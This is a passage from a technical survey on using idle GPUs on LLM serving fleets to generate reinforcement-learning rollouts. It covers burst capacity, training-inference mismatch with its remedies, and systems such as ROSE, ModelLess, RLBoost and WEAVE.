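### Capacity kept for bursts

One-minute averages hide much of the variation in traffic. Gao and colleagues examined three five-minute stretches of the Microsoft trace second by second, and found that traffic in the busiest second was 4.22, 1.58 and 1.73 times the average for its stretch. Autoscaling, which adds and removes copies of a model as load changes, is too slow to follow such bursts. Yang and colleagues cite one commercial autoscaler that aims for 60% GPU utilization by default, leaving 40% as a margin. Some autoscalers also keep an unneeded copy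 running for five minutes after load falls, in case it rises again.

Modal, a cloud company that pools GPUs from several providers, keeps a buffer of this kind. Cowen, Mancuso and Mobin estimate in *Recycling the World Computer* that Modal's fleet has 300,000 idle GPU-hours a month on chips with at least 80 gigabytes of memory, equivalent to about 410 GPUs running continuously. At least a tenth of this idle time is on machines that Modal is about to give up, which can't accept new customers while the existing ones finish. To use the buffer for background work, Modal must be able to stop that work within tens or hundreds of milliseconds. An interrupted rollout would lose its progress unless the system had saved it.

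Companies also hold GPUs for models that few people use. *C2CServe* (2026) reports that in a three-week Alibaba trace of 89 models, the median active model was idle for 96% of the hours observed. Bursts of demand often came at different times for different models, so combined demand was smoother than demand for any single model. Giving each model its own GPUs therefore leaves more capacity idle than letting the models share.

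In *ModelLess*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026) estimated how much of this time a company could lend to other work. They replayed a week of requests to 223 services at the Chinese company Ant Group, which together held 1,100 Nvidia H20 GPUs. In their simulation, a service gave up its GPUs after 60 seconds without a request and took them back when the next one arrived. If the service could resume within five seconds, the company could lend 38% of the GPU-time, equivalent to 417 GPUs. If resuming took four minutes, as it does when a large model has to start from disk, less than 8% was available, even when the 60-second wait was replaced with the best wait for each service.

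The median idle gap lasted 62 seconds, but gaps longer than an hour made up 59% of the idle GPU-time. A job that borrowed the idle GPUs would have to give back a typical one about 99 times a day, but it would do most of its work in the long gaps.

The 38% is an upper bound. Shi and colleagues selected services with little traffic, assumed an unlimited supply of other work, and ignored the need to find enough free GPUs together to run a large model. They also set loose limits on delays. When they allowed no more than 1% of a service's requests to wait for it to resume, only about 15% of GPU-time was available, even if the service could resume in five seconds. But the estimate leaves out about 3,000 GPUs assigned to services with no real traffic, which the company kept running for later tests or in case it had to go back to an older version.

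### Unused memory and compute on busy GPUs

Yang and colleagues measured memory on an H100 serving a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. The weights took up 43.9 GiB (a GiB is slightly more than a gigabyte), and 20 to 31 GiB stayed unused as the KV cache grew and shrank. Autoscaling can't recover this memory because it removes only whole copies of a model. The unused memory could hold an 8-billion-parameter model at two bytes per weight, with a little room for its cache, but not a second copy of the Mistral model.

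Gao and colleagues report average utilization of 18.9% for compute and 14.3% for memory. They got these figures by replaying a 24-hour production trace on eight H800s running Qwen3-8B, not by measuring a live fleet. Compute utilization would have been roughly twice as high if four GPUs had handled the same load. The memory figure is hard to interpret because, at two bytes per weight, a full copy of Qwen3-8B would fill about 20% of an H800's 80 gigabytes. The figure may refer to memory bandwidth, or Gao and colleagues may have split the model across several GPUs.

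*Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher utilization on a live platform for AI agents with more than 10,000 GPUs. Over the two-week study, utilization averaged 74.8% during the day on weekdays. The two results may not be directly comparable, because a common measure of GPU utilization counts a chip as busy whenever any program is running on it, even if most of its arithmetic units are idle. Still, it would be a mistake to apply the 18.9% to serving fleets in general.

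### What already fills the trough

Serving hardware can stay busy even when requests drop. On weekday nights, requests to the agent platform fell to 17.6% of their daytime level, but GPU utilization fell only from 74.8% to 61.4%. The GPU figures cover the whole cluster while the request figures come from a sample, so other work may account for some of the difference. A GPU can also count as busy by the usual measure while handling fewer requests at a time, in which case there is more room for rollouts than the 61.4% figure implies.

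Agents can work at night without waiting for a person, but in Zheng and colleagues' data from this platform, they flattened the daily curve of requests only somewhat. Automated triggers rather than users started 35.8% of tasks, and these tasks were spread more evenly over the day. But they were smaller than the tasks users started, with shorter inputs and outputs, and didn't come close to filling the overnight trough. Users didn't leave many long jobs running overnight either. Half of the tasks they started finished within about 21 seconds, and 99% within 25 minutes. Agents could fill more of the trough if people start giving them work that takes hours.

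Users in other time zones also use some of the capacity that would otherwise stand idle at night, but they don't fill it evenly. Traffic in the trace that Nixon and colleagues studied peaked in the afternoon and evening Greenwich time, when it is daytime in the Americas and late afternoon or night in much of Europe. A company with customers around the world can still have a daily trough in demand if most of them live in a few regions.

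Companies can also move some demand into quiet hours. DeepSeek offered automatic night-time discounts, and OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft sell batch inference. *BatchGen* (Xu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) explains that batch customers submit many inputs together and get the results once the whole set is finished. The provider can therefore wait for free GPUs. The paper describes batch inference as one of the fastest-growing uses of AI computing but gives no growth figures. Batch inference competes directly for idle GPUs with training rollouts, which can also wait.

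Autoscaling removes some of the idle capacity. A company that rents GPUs by the hour can return them at night and stop paying, so keeping them for rollouts would cost the normal price. A company that owns its GPUs, or has a long lease, can't save money this way and has more reason to use them for other work.

Alibaba's fleet shows how steady demand can become when a company runs many kinds of work together. *Beyond Scalar Flexibility* (Li, 2026) analyzes 185 days of records from 155,410 GPUs used for training, online and offline inference, and development. Almost all the GPUs were assigned to some job. The paper estimates the fleet's power use from these records, and the gap between a day's highest and lowest hours averaged only about 6% of the typical level. These figures suggest that few machines had no work assigned, though they don't show how much arithmetic the assigned GPUs were doing.

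Even when compute is scarce, GPUs can sit idle in one part of a company while jobs wait in another. Shi and colleagues describe this problem at Ant Group, where online, batch and rollout products had separate GPUs. But scarcity also gives companies a reason to share GPUs, and those that already do have less idle capacity left for a new training run. Most of this evidence comes from Chinese companies and may not apply to the leading American laboratories.

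### What an idle GPU costs

An idle GPU still uses electricity. An H100 serving a model of about 70 billion parameters draws around 300 watts with one request at a time and 600 watts when fully loaded, according to ML.ENERGY measurements cited in *inference-fleet-sim* (2026). Li estimated that Alibaba's low-priority jobs accounted for 5.99 megawatts, but that stopping them would save only 3.55 megawatts, because their GPUs would remain switched on.

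The extra electricity needed to put idle GPUs to work is cheap compared with the GPUs. If DeepSeek's H800s behaved like the H100 in those measurements, using the 9,840 spare GPU-hours each day would add about 3 megawatt-hours. That electricity would cost about $300 before cooling, assuming a price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The same GPU-hours are worth $19,680 at the rental price of $2 per GPU-hour that DeepSeek used in its own accounts.

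The larger cost may be the sales the company forgoes. DeepSeek calculated that a day's traffic would have brought in $562,027 if it had charged R1 prices for every token, or about $12.90 for each GPU-hour used. If it could fill the spare hours with batch customers paying half as much, it would earn about $63,500 a day, more than three times the rental value. This estimate is generous. DeepSeek's actual revenue was substantially lower because V3 was cheaper than R1 and the website and app were free.

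If nobody would have bought the spare hours, SemiAnalysis is close to right in calling this compute effectively free, and rollouts cost little more than electricity. If batch customers were waiting, rollouts cost the company whatever those customers would have paid. DeepSeek was already using its spare nodes at night for research and training, so rollouts from a new run would have displaced some of that work.

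## How does generating rollouts differ from answering users?

A user waits for a single answer, while a trainer may have to wait for hundreds of rollouts. Companies therefore judge a serving system by how soon the first token appears and how quickly the rest follow. For batch work, which includes rollouts, Xu and colleagues measure how long the whole batch takes to finish. A rollout can pause for a few seconds without delaying the batch, unless it is among the last to finish. Gao and colleagues rely on this tolerance in *ROSE*, where users' requests have limits of milliseconds but rollouts can be delayed by seconds.

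### Bursts and shared prompts

Users send requests independently, so demand on a large fleet follows a daily curve with short bursts. A synchronous trainer releases a whole batch of tasks at once, then releases no more until the next weight update. In a talk summarized in AI Engineer's *Building Cursor Composer*, Lee Robinson of Cursor contrasted the large bursts of demand in training with the company's ordinary traffic. The bursts also vary in size. In one of the *ROSE* tests, the system kept starting groups of rollouts until enough groups had mixed rewards, and one step took 5.7 times as many rollouts as the batch size. But rollouts, like batch jobs, can wait in a queue until GPUs are free.

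The rollouts in a GRPO group can share the KV cache of their common prompt. In multi-turn tasks, the model also reads the result of each action. Prefill made up 77% and 86% of the tokens in the two multi-turn tasks that Gao and colleagues measured, which is why reusing the cache helped so much in their tests. Extra GPUs help more with multi-turn tasks than with single-turn ones, where a few long decodes determine the rollout time. Adding GPUs cut the average rollout time of the 8-billion-parameter model from 607 to 435 seconds.

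Some user traffic now looks similar to rollout traffic. *Bridging Agent Semantics with Spot Capacity* (2026) cites a study of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot in which the median prompt had about 68,000 tokens, the median cached part had 63,000 and the median output had only 247. A fleet that serves coding agents therefore already handles long, mostly cached inputs.

### Stragglers

Users also ask for long answers, but one user's long answer needn't delay anyone else's. In a production trace for DeepSeek-R1, Xu and colleagues found that the longest output was 9.2 times as long as the 95th percentile. They estimate that existing engines lose 10% to 70% of the performance they could achieve on a batch by waiting for such long outputs.

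Rollouts vary just as much in length. *RollPacker* reports that three quarters of responses to math, code and model-graded tasks were shorter than about 1,100 tokens, but the longest reached 16,000.

Ordinary serving engines make stragglers worse because they keep each text on the GPU where it started. BatchGen, a system by Xu and colleagues, can move a text to another GPU or spread a straggler over several idle GPUs. On 128 GPUs, it cut batch completion time by a factor of up to 2.3.

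Starting more rollouts than the trainer needs, as APRIL does, avoids waiting for the slowest ones. But the first rollouts to finish tend to be short, so if hard problems need long answers, the trainer will get too few rollouts on those problems.

RollPacker saves slow prompts for later to avoid this bias. In most steps, it starts 25% more prompts than it needs and 25% more responses to each, or about 56% more rollouts. Prompts that don't finish in time go into a queue, and when the queue is full, the system runs them all in one long step without cutting any off. This made a cycle of five steps 1.48 times as fast, and accuracy was nearly the same as in ordinary synchronous training. Some bias toward short answers probably remains, because the system still discards the slowest responses to prompts that finish in time.

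APRIL instead saves the tokens of unfinished attempts and continues those attempts in the next step. These partial rollouts waste less work, but their later tokens come from newer weights than their earlier ones. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) points out that putting off long responses also makes the contents of each batch depend on how the attempts turned out.

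### Interrupting and moving a rollout

Saving tokens also lets a rollout move to another machine. If its sandbox survives, the new machine needs only the text so far and can rebuild the KV cache by prefill, which is much faster than generating the text again. *Belayer* (2026) describes a failure-recovery system that saves new output every 256 tokens, so an interruption loses little work.

*RLBoost* (2025) reports a test in which three of six generator instances disappeared during a step. Moving their unfinished rollouts added less delay than starting them over: 33% less when the interruption came after 100 seconds, and 76% less when it came after 200 seconds. A serving fleet that takes its GPUs back many times a day would therefore gain a lot from keeping the tokens already generated.

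Restarting interrupted rollouts can also bias the training data. Suppose each machine has a 5% chance of returning to serving in any minute. A two-minute rollout has a 90% chance of finishing without interruption, but a thirty-minute rollout has only a 21% chance. Since each restart may produce a different answer, the attempts that finish will be shorter on average than the model's normal output. Resuming from the saved tokens removes this bias if the trainer waits for the long attempts.

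### What the generator must report

A user needs only the text of an answer, but the trainer also needs the probability the generator assigned to each token it chose, because methods such as GRPO compare that with the probability the current model assigns to the same token.

Ordinary serving settings can make the reported probability wrong. With top-p sampling, the system drops the least likely tokens and rescales the probabilities of the rest. If the remaining tokens had a combined probability of 0.9, a token with an original probability of 0.45 is drawn half the time. Li and colleagues say the generator should report the probability it used, which is 0.5 here. It should also return the tokens themselves, because the same text can split into tokens in more than one way.

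The trainer also needs a record of which version of the weights produced each token. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a run in which machines could load new weights during a rollout, so one version number for the whole rollout would not have been enough.

### Same weights, different probabilities

Even with identical weights, the generator and the trainer can give the same token different probabilities. They use different software, often with different numerical precision. Computers also round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total. The order may depend on how many texts the GPU is processing at once. On a GPU that also serves users, the number of rollouts running together would rise and fall with traffic.

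*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The generator's top choice after "The problem states" was "that". The trainer, using the same weights, instead favored a colon followed by a blank line, to which it assigned a 56% probability.

The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, where a router chooses which parts of the network, called experts, process each token. If two experts have scores of 2.004 and 2.001, rounding can easily reverse their order, since it can change a number by up to 0.4% in a common 16-bit format. The generator and the trainer then send the token through different weights. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that the two programs' probabilities differed only slightly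 in a model without experts, but occasionally differed sharply in a mixture-of-experts model, and more so when the programs chose different experts at more layers.

A small example shows how this biases the update. At some point in a solution, the next word can be "so" or "thus", and both lead to a correct answer with an advantage of +1. The trainer gives "so" a probability of 0.4, but the generator used a different expert and gives it 0.5. In the gradient, each "so" raises that word's score by 0.6 and each "thus" lowers it by 0.4. Over 100 rollouts, the total should be zero, but it isn't:

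if the generator agreed: 40 × 0.6 − 60 × 0.4 = 0

with the mismatch: 50 × 0.6 − 50 × 0.4 = +10

The update makes "so" more likely even though it was no better than "thus". After a mistake, when advantages are negative, the same error pushes the trainer's probabilities away from the generator's.

These errors can make a training run fail. The paper with the Qwen3-8B example also introduces VeXact, a generator whose probabilities match the trainer's exactly, and compares it with vLLM on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. The average training reward rose to 0.574 with vLLM, then fell to 0.255 after step 280, while it reached 0.753 with VeXact. Training a smaller model with GRPO also failed with vLLM, even when the trainer used the probabilities that vLLM reported, so reporting probabilities accurately is necessary but may not be enough.

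### Correcting the mismatch

One remedy is to multiply each token's update by an importance weight, the kind of ratio that V-trace uses. Here the weight is the trainer's probability divided by the generator's. In the example, "so" gets a weight of 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8 and "thus" gets 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2. The total is then 50 × 0.8 × 0.6 − 50 × 1.2 × 0.4 = 0, as it should be. Truncated importance weights have a ceiling, often 2, which limits extreme values but leaves some of the bias, as in V-trace. In the VeXact tests, truncating the weights and discarding the rollouts with the most mismatch gave results close to those of exact agreement.

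Yu and colleagues trained three mixture-of-experts models on grade-school math problems to compare several remedies. The table gives each method's average accuracy, in percent, on five math benchmarks over three runs.

| Remedy | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.9 | 35.2 | 67.8 |
| None | 31.0 | 35.8 | 68.3 |
| More precise 16-bit format | 31.0 | 36.1 | 68.5 |
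| Truncated weights | 31.4 | 36.0 | 69.1 |
| IcePop | 34.2 | 36.7 | 69.0 |
| CIS | 34.8 | 37.2 | 69.9 |

IcePop ignores tokens whose weight falls outside a fixed range. Yu and colleagues designed CIS, which lowers the ceiling for tokens to which the trainer assigns a high probability. CIS performed only slightly better than IcePop, and truncated weights barely helped the first model, whose results varied widely between runs. Training without any remedy still improved all three models. The VeXact comparison suggests that the damage may appear only after hundreds of steps.

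Correcting for mismatch matters more when the generator runs at lower precision. Li and colleagues trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on number puzzles for 40 steps. Accuracy reached 46.5% with a 16-bit generator but only 26.4% with an 8-bit one. Truncated weights raised the 8-bit result to 43.2%. Score centering, which subtracts the average bias at each position, restored it to 46.5%, but the generator had to report the probabilities of the 128 most likely tokens at every position. Score centering did much worse than truncated weights when the generator used an out-of-date copy of the model, so a remedy for one kind of mismatch may not work for another.

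Routing replay removes one cause of the mismatch. In Cursor's run, the inference engine returned the experts it had chosen for every token at every layer, and the trainer used the same ones unless they looked implausible. Cursor says checking for implausible choices reduced the largest mismatches but gives no figures. The extra data is manageable. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model that selects six experts in each of its 40 layers, or 240 choices per token. At two bytes per choice, the routing data for a rollout of 32,768 tokens would take up about 16 megabytes.

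Cursor also changed the trainer to match the generator. It used a 4-bit format for the experts in the trainer's forward pass to allow fast inference, and kept 8 bits for the backward pass, which ran only on the training cluster. Even a small change, using a faster approximation for division, made the run fail after about a hundred steps.

Some shortcuts that work well for users would make it harder to match the trainer's probabilities. When part of a conversation's cache is missing, DeepSeek's V4.1 system recomputes only the last 128 tokens, which gives an approximate result that depends on where the cached text ended. DeepSeek reports little effect on answer quality, but a trainer that processed the full text exactly would calculate slightly different probabilities.

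None of these remedies requires different chips. A company that controls both its serving engine and its trainer can switch off the shortcuts, save unfinished rollouts and return the extra data. One that rents capacity through another company's ordinary text service can still move work between machines, but it may not get the probabilities or expert choices that the trainer needs.

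## How have developers run rollouts on serving hardware?

The clearest public account of a company using its live service's GPUs for rollouts comes from Cursor. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Cassano said that Cursor was serving Composer 1.5 while it trained Composer 2. When few people were using the older model, Cursor used some of its inference GPUs to speed up the training run. DeepSeek also moved serving nodes to research and training at night, but it didn't say whether those nodes generated rollouts.

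The borrowed GPUs joined a run that Cursor had already spread over several sites. One cluster did all the training, while smaller clusters around the world generated rollouts. Cassano recalled four clusters in total and said that very large single clusters are hard to find. Dzhulgakov said that one twice the size would have been significantly harder to get. He described the conventional arrangement as a single cluster with a very fast network that does everything, with about two thirds of its GPUs generating rollouts. Moving generation elsewhere shrinks that expensive cluster to about a third of its size.

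Cursor confirms much of this in its technical report. The run used GPUs in three regions, which is consistent with four clusters because a region can contain more than one. Fireworks ran the inference on clusters in the United States and Europe. Cursor doesn't mention GPUs borrowed from Composer 1.5 in the main text, but it describes two features that would have made borrowing easier. The training job kept going through many partial or full outages of the services around it, and Cursor's software could automatically move GPUs to a temporary deployment to evaluate the model.

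Neither the interview nor the main text of the report gives the number of borrowed GPUs, the hours they worked or the share of rollouts they produced. The evidence is Cassano's word that a serving fleet did part of the work of training a model with 1.04 trillion parameters. That part could have been very small. He said the GPUs sped up the run, but didn't say they replaced machines Cursor would otherwise have rented.

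### Switching whole machines

The simplest way to lend a serving machine for rollouts is to change the model it runs. The machine stops accepting users' requests, finishes the ones it has, removes the serving model from GPU memory, loads the rollout model and restarts the inference software. When user demand returns, it reverses these steps, and any unfinished rollouts have to stop or move. Gao and colleagues found that reloading and restarting took tens of seconds. Shi and colleagues measured 244 to 277 seconds for GLM-5.2, which takes up 373 gigabytes.

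For a company that switches once in the evening and once in the morning, the two switches take up less than 2% of an eight-hour night, even at 277 seconds each. Sharing hardware between serving and training is older than large-scale reinforcement learning on language models. As Gao and colleagues note, Lyra, a scheduler from 2023, lent idle inference servers to training jobs a whole machine at a time, and Ekya (2022) balanced inference and retraining on shared GPUs. Switching during the day is harder because traffic can rise within seconds.

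ModelLess, the system Shi and colleagues built at Ant Group, shortens the switch by doing most of the work in advance. It fully starts each model once, then puts it to "sleep", keeping its weights in the server's ordinary memory and its compiled software ready to run. It then wakes the model by just copying the weights back to the GPUs. GLM-5.2 released its eight GPUs in about a second and woke in 2.9 to 4.4 seconds.

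ModelLess reassigns a whole group of GPUs at a time. For example, after a service has gone 30 seconds without a request, it goes to sleep and a second model wakes on its GPUs. When the service's next request arrives, the second model stops accepting work, handles its unfinished requests and releases its memory, and then the service wakes. A model must also reject new requests until it is fully awake. In Shi and colleagues' tests, two engines crashed when a wave of requests arrived before then.

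ModelLess can pause batch requests by saving their KV cache in ordinary memory, then resume them later. Pausing rollouts could leave the trainer's own GPUs, often far more numerous, sitting idle, so ModelLess instead moves unfinished rollouts to another copy of the model, which continues from the saved tokens. Each rollout job also reserves a minimum number of copies that users' services can't displace. To add a copy, the system takes the current weights from one that has already generated text with them.

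Shi and colleagues tested ModelLess with batch requests on one server with eight 141-gigabyte H20 GPUs. A 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model used four of the GPUs to answer 336 online requests over almost four hours, about one every 42 seconds. Whenever that model had been idle for 30 seconds, GLM-5.2 took over all eight GPUs to work on long batch prompts. In the run that paused unfinished requests, GLM-5.2 held the GPUs 81% of the time. The server's GPUs spent 51.5% of the run on logged computation, compared with 1.0% for the online service alone.

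Shi and colleagues paused unfinished requests in one run, and in a second run they aborted them and restarted them later. Pausing produced 22% more text per unit of time that GLM-5.2 occupied the GPUs, after a correction for engine failures in the second run. They ran each method only once, and the long prompts and answers favored pausing.

Sharing the hardware caused occasional long waits for users. With pausing, the median wait for the first token was 176 milliseconds, but the wait exceeded two seconds for about 12% of requests and ten seconds for the slowest 1%. Such delays might be acceptable for a rarely used service but would be a serious problem for a popular one.

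The test didn't include rollouts, but Shi and colleagues estimated how much borrowed GPU-time interruptions would waste if the method were used for rollouts. With prompts of about 64,000 tokens, moving unfinished requests would waste 1.5% to 6% of that time if the prompt's cache survived, and 14% to 33% if it didn't. The higher range may be more realistic for a long rollout that moves to another machine, since that machine may not have the rollout's cache. Shorter rollouts would waste less time.

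### Keeping both models on one GPU

Gao and colleagues at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Alibaba developed ROSE, which avoids repeated switching by keeping the rollout model in GPU memory alongside the serving model. It borrows the serving GPUs whose KV caches have recently used the least memory and loads the rollout model onto them in at most five seconds. From then on, users' requests have priority for memory and computing time.

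Each model arranges its KV cache differently, so one model can't simply write into another's space. ROSE gives each model its own continuous range of memory addresses, but assigns physical memory to those addresses in pages of about 2 megabytes. It can then move a page from one model to another without rearranging either cache.

ROSE also reserves part of each GPU's memory, for example 20%, for sudden growth in the serving cache. When serving starts to use the reserve, ROSE immediately halves the rollout cache's allowance, aborts the rollouts whose pages it needs and sends those rollouts to other GPUs. It doesn't raise the allowance until the next training step, so memory doesn't keep moving back and forth between serving and rollouts during a burst. Even in quiet periods, ROSE keeps a rollout's unused cache pages for only about 10 seconds, because most tool calls finish within that time.

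To share computing time, ROSE runs only one model at a time on each GPU. Before giving a rollout a turn, it calculates how long each user's request can still wait:

slack = arrival time + target − current time − predicted prefill time

ROSE lets a GPU work on rollouts until it has to start on a waiting request to meet that request's deadline. If a request arrived 200 milliseconds ago, its first token is due within 500 milliseconds of arrival, and prefill will take 180, the GPU has 120 milliseconds of slack to spend on a rollout. When several requests are waiting, ROSE uses the smallest slack. It applies a similar rule to the time between tokens during decode. It also splits rollout prefill into chunks of, say, 512 tokens, so that one long rollout can't delay a user's request. If a rollout makes no progress for about two seconds, ROSE moves it to another GPU.

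The rollout scheduler fills the dedicated rollout GPUs first, up to about 16 rollouts each, and sends only the excess to serving GPUs. It chooses a GPU for each rollout again at every turn, so a rollout can move to a serving GPU and later return. Where possible, it picks the GPU that still has the rollout's cache. In a test of five training steps, these rules sped up rollouts by a factor of 1.16 for an 8-billion-parameter model and 1.48 for a 32-billion-parameter model, compared with keeping each rollout on one GPU.

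### ROSE's results

In their main tests, Gao and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 on FrozenLake with 16 dedicated H800s, and the 32-billion-parameter version on ALFWorld with 48. ROSE could borrow up to 16 more H800s for the smaller model and 64 for the larger. The borrowed GPUs were serving Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, which answered requests replayed from a 24-hour Microsoft trace.

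The table gives ROSE's average training throughput as a multiple of the throughput of systems that use only the dedicated GPUs. ROLL is the training framework that ROSE extends, and AReaL is the asynchronous system mentioned earlier.

| Compared with | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| ROLL with GRPO | 1.31 | 1.46 |
| ROLL with DAPO | 1.42 | 3.31 |
| AReaL | 1.44 | 2.69 |

ROSE's gain over ROLL was larger with DAPO because DAPO needs groups with mixed rewards, which can suddenly multiply the number of rollouts. ROSE's final training scores were nearly identical to the other systems'.

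ROSE had more hardware than the systems in the table, because borrowing GPUs raised the number available for rollouts from 8 to as many as 24 for the smaller model and from 16 to as many as 80 for the larger. The comparison therefore shows that shared GPUs can speed up a run, but not how many dedicated GPUs they could replace.

Another of Gao and colleagues' tests allows a rough estimate. They started with eight dedicated rollout GPUs and the 8-billion-parameter model. Adding 4, 8 and 16 serving GPUs made rollouts 1.26, 1.45 and 1.69 times as fast. If rollout speed grew in proportion to the number of dedicated GPUs, the 16 shared ones would have been worth about five and a half:

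8 × 1.69 − 8 ≈ 5.5

Stragglers limit the benefit of extra dedicated GPUs too, so it would probably have taken more than that to match the speed.

Gao and colleagues also compared ROSE with two other ways of sharing the serving GPUs. ServerlessLLM switches whole GPUs between models. Prism keeps two models on one GPU but lacks ROSE's slack rules and doesn't keep the rollouts' caches between turns. The table gives the average rollout time and the wait that 99% of users' requests stayed within (the 99th percentile).

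| Rollout model and method | Rollout time (s) | Wait for first token (ms) | Time per later token (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **8B:** target | – | 500 | 150 |
| ServerlessLLM, no rollouts | – | 315 | 118 |
| ROSE | 496 | 338 | 136 |
| ServerlessLLM with rollouts | 652 | 1,166 | 136 |
| Prism | 732 | 973 | 115 |
| **32B:** target | – | 1,000 | 450 |
| ServerlessLLM, no rollouts | – | 716 | 313 |
| ROSE | 960 | 838 | 398 |
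| ServerlessLLM with rollouts | 1,162 | 2,426 | 565 |
| Prism | 1,301 | 1,625 | 352 |

Only ROSE met both targets while generating rollouts, and it also finished the rollouts fastest. A simpler version of ROSE that divided GPU memory equally between the two models was much slower for users, with a 99th-percentile time per token of about 1.5 seconds in the 8-billion-parameter test. Letting serving take memory from rollouts lowered this to 163 milliseconds, which was still above the target, so ROSE also needed the slack rules to meet it.

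ROSE still slowed the service. Its 99th-percentile time per token was higher than ServerlessLLM's was without rollouts, by 16% in the smaller test and 27% in the larger one. The targets were also loose. At 450 milliseconds per token, a user receives just over two tokens a second. Gao and colleagues elsewhere give 50 milliseconds as an example target, which these services would have missed even without rollouts. When they doubled the traffic in the 8-billion-parameter test, the time per token reached 150.1 milliseconds, just over the target, and rollouts took 15% longer.

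### Room for a second model

Shi and colleagues object that a second model takes up memory the serving model could use for its KV cache. They calculate that a 373-gigabyte model spread over eight 141-gigabyte GPUs would occupy about 47 gigabytes on each, a third of the memory. The GPUs could then handle fewer requests at once, which could reduce the spare capacity that made sharing attractive.

The problem is worse with models as large as Composer 2. Dzhulgakov said a full copy of its weights takes up about one terabyte. If a company spread a serving model of that size over sixteen 141-gigabyte GPUs, each GPU would have about 79 gigabytes left for the cache. Adding a rollout model of the same size would leave about 16 gigabytes per GPU for the two models' caches to share.

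Spreading both models over more GPUs would use less memory on each one. With 64 GPUs, the second model would take up only about 16 gigabytes per GPU. But all 64 would then have to work together on each rollout, and a burst of user requests could interrupt the whole group. ROSE's largest model had 32 billion parameters, and Gao and colleagues didn't test sharing on groups as large as 64 GPUs.

The tests were also short. ROSE's longest training run lasted 100 steps, whereas the training failure in the VeXact comparison appeared only after step 280. The nearly identical scores are encouraging, but they don't rule out a problem that builds up over thousands of steps.

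### Interruptible machines

RLBoost assumes that the owner can take a machine back at any time. Cloud companies rent out spare machines on these terms as "spot instances", at discounts of up to 90%. *RLBoost* points out that rollouts could also run on the unused GPUs that companies hold in reserve for online services.

RLBoost keeps a reserved cluster for training and adds interruptible machines for rollouts. At the start of each step, the training GPUs also generate rollouts for a limited time while the other machines receive the new weights. The training GPUs then pass their unfinished rollouts to those machines and start training on the ones that are ready. All the rollouts in a step come from the latest weights, so RLBoost keeps its GPUs busy without asynchronous training.

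RLBoost adjusts the length of this first period after every step:

new period = old period + (trainer's waiting time − rollout machines' waiting time) / η

η controls how quickly the period changes. Suppose the trainer spent 60 seconds waiting for rollouts, the interruptible machines spent 20 seconds waiting for the trainer, and η is 4. The period then grows by 10 seconds, so the training GPUs generate more of the text themselves in the next step. If interruptible machines become plentiful, the trainer waits less and the period shrinks.

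RLBoost also avoids taking more machines than the trainer can use. If six interruptible machines generated text for 200 seconds and four groups of training GPUs did so for 50, the step needed 1,400 machine-seconds of generation. If training took 140 seconds, ten interruptible machines could have generated all the text in that time, so RLBoost would use at most ten in the next step.

A central manager collects each token as soon as a machine generates it, so a rollout can continue on another machine when its own disappears or becomes overloaded. A machine that becomes available mid-step can fetch the current weights and start immediately.

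In tests on H100s with models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, RLBoost trained 1.51 to 1.97 times as fast as a system that used only ordinary rented GPUs, and processed 28% to 49% more tokens per dollar. The per-dollar result is stronger evidence of savings than ROSE's throughput figures because it includes the cost of the extra machines. But the savings depended on spot prices, and the tests' interruptions followed records of spot availability. An operator serving users may take machines back more often, and at the same times every day.

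Gao and colleagues compared ROSE with a version of RLBoost that they strengthened with slightly off-policy training. ROSE ran rollouts 1.20 times as fast as RLBoost with the 8-billion-parameter model and 1.26 times as fast with the 32-billion-parameter model. RLBoost spent about 7% of its GPU time recovering from interruptions, while ROSE spent less than 1% loading the rollout model. But Gao and colleagues chose a two-hour period in which the supply of spot machines changed a lot. In the larger test, ROSE could also borrow up to 64 GPUs, while RLBoost had at most 32.

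### Dedicated chips for rollouts

A company can also use serving-type chips for rollouts without taking any from users. In *WEAVE*, Wu, Cao and colleagues used 328 Nvidia H20s for rollouts and 328 H800s for training, all reserved for reinforcement learning.

An H800 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second, reads 3.35 terabytes a second from memory, and costs $5.28 an hour. An H20 can perform 148 trillion operations a second, reads 4 terabytes a second, and costs $1.85 an hour. For the same money, the H20 provides 3.4 times as much memory bandwidth as the H800, while the H800 provides 2.3 times as much arithmetic. The H20 is therefore better suited to decode and the H800 to computing weight updates. Ant Group also serves users on H20s, which suggests that serving and rollouts benefit from the same kind of chip.

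When rollouts and training run on separate chips, synchronous training leaves each group of chips idle while the other works. In Wu and colleagues' tests, this waiting more than canceled out the savings from cheaper chips. Simply separating the two jobs cost about $940 an hour, compared with $710 for a system that did both on the same GPUs.

WEAVE fills idle GPU time with other training runs. While one model's rollouts run on the H20s, another model trains on the H800s, and then they swap. Starting a job from scratch on a server can take up to 135 seconds, so WEAVE keeps each job's data in the server's main memory and switches between jobs in a few seconds. On a two-week trace of production jobs, WEAVE cut the cost to about $510 an hour while keeping every job within its agreed limit on delay.

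This approach needs a steady supply of smaller jobs. Alibaba's clusters handled more than 14,000 reinforcement learning jobs in September 2025, and the most common ones trained models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. A company with one very large run would have no other run to fill the gaps. It could instead train asynchronously, or use its rollout chips to serve users while the chips wait for new weights.

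## How can distant machines keep up with a model that keeps changing?

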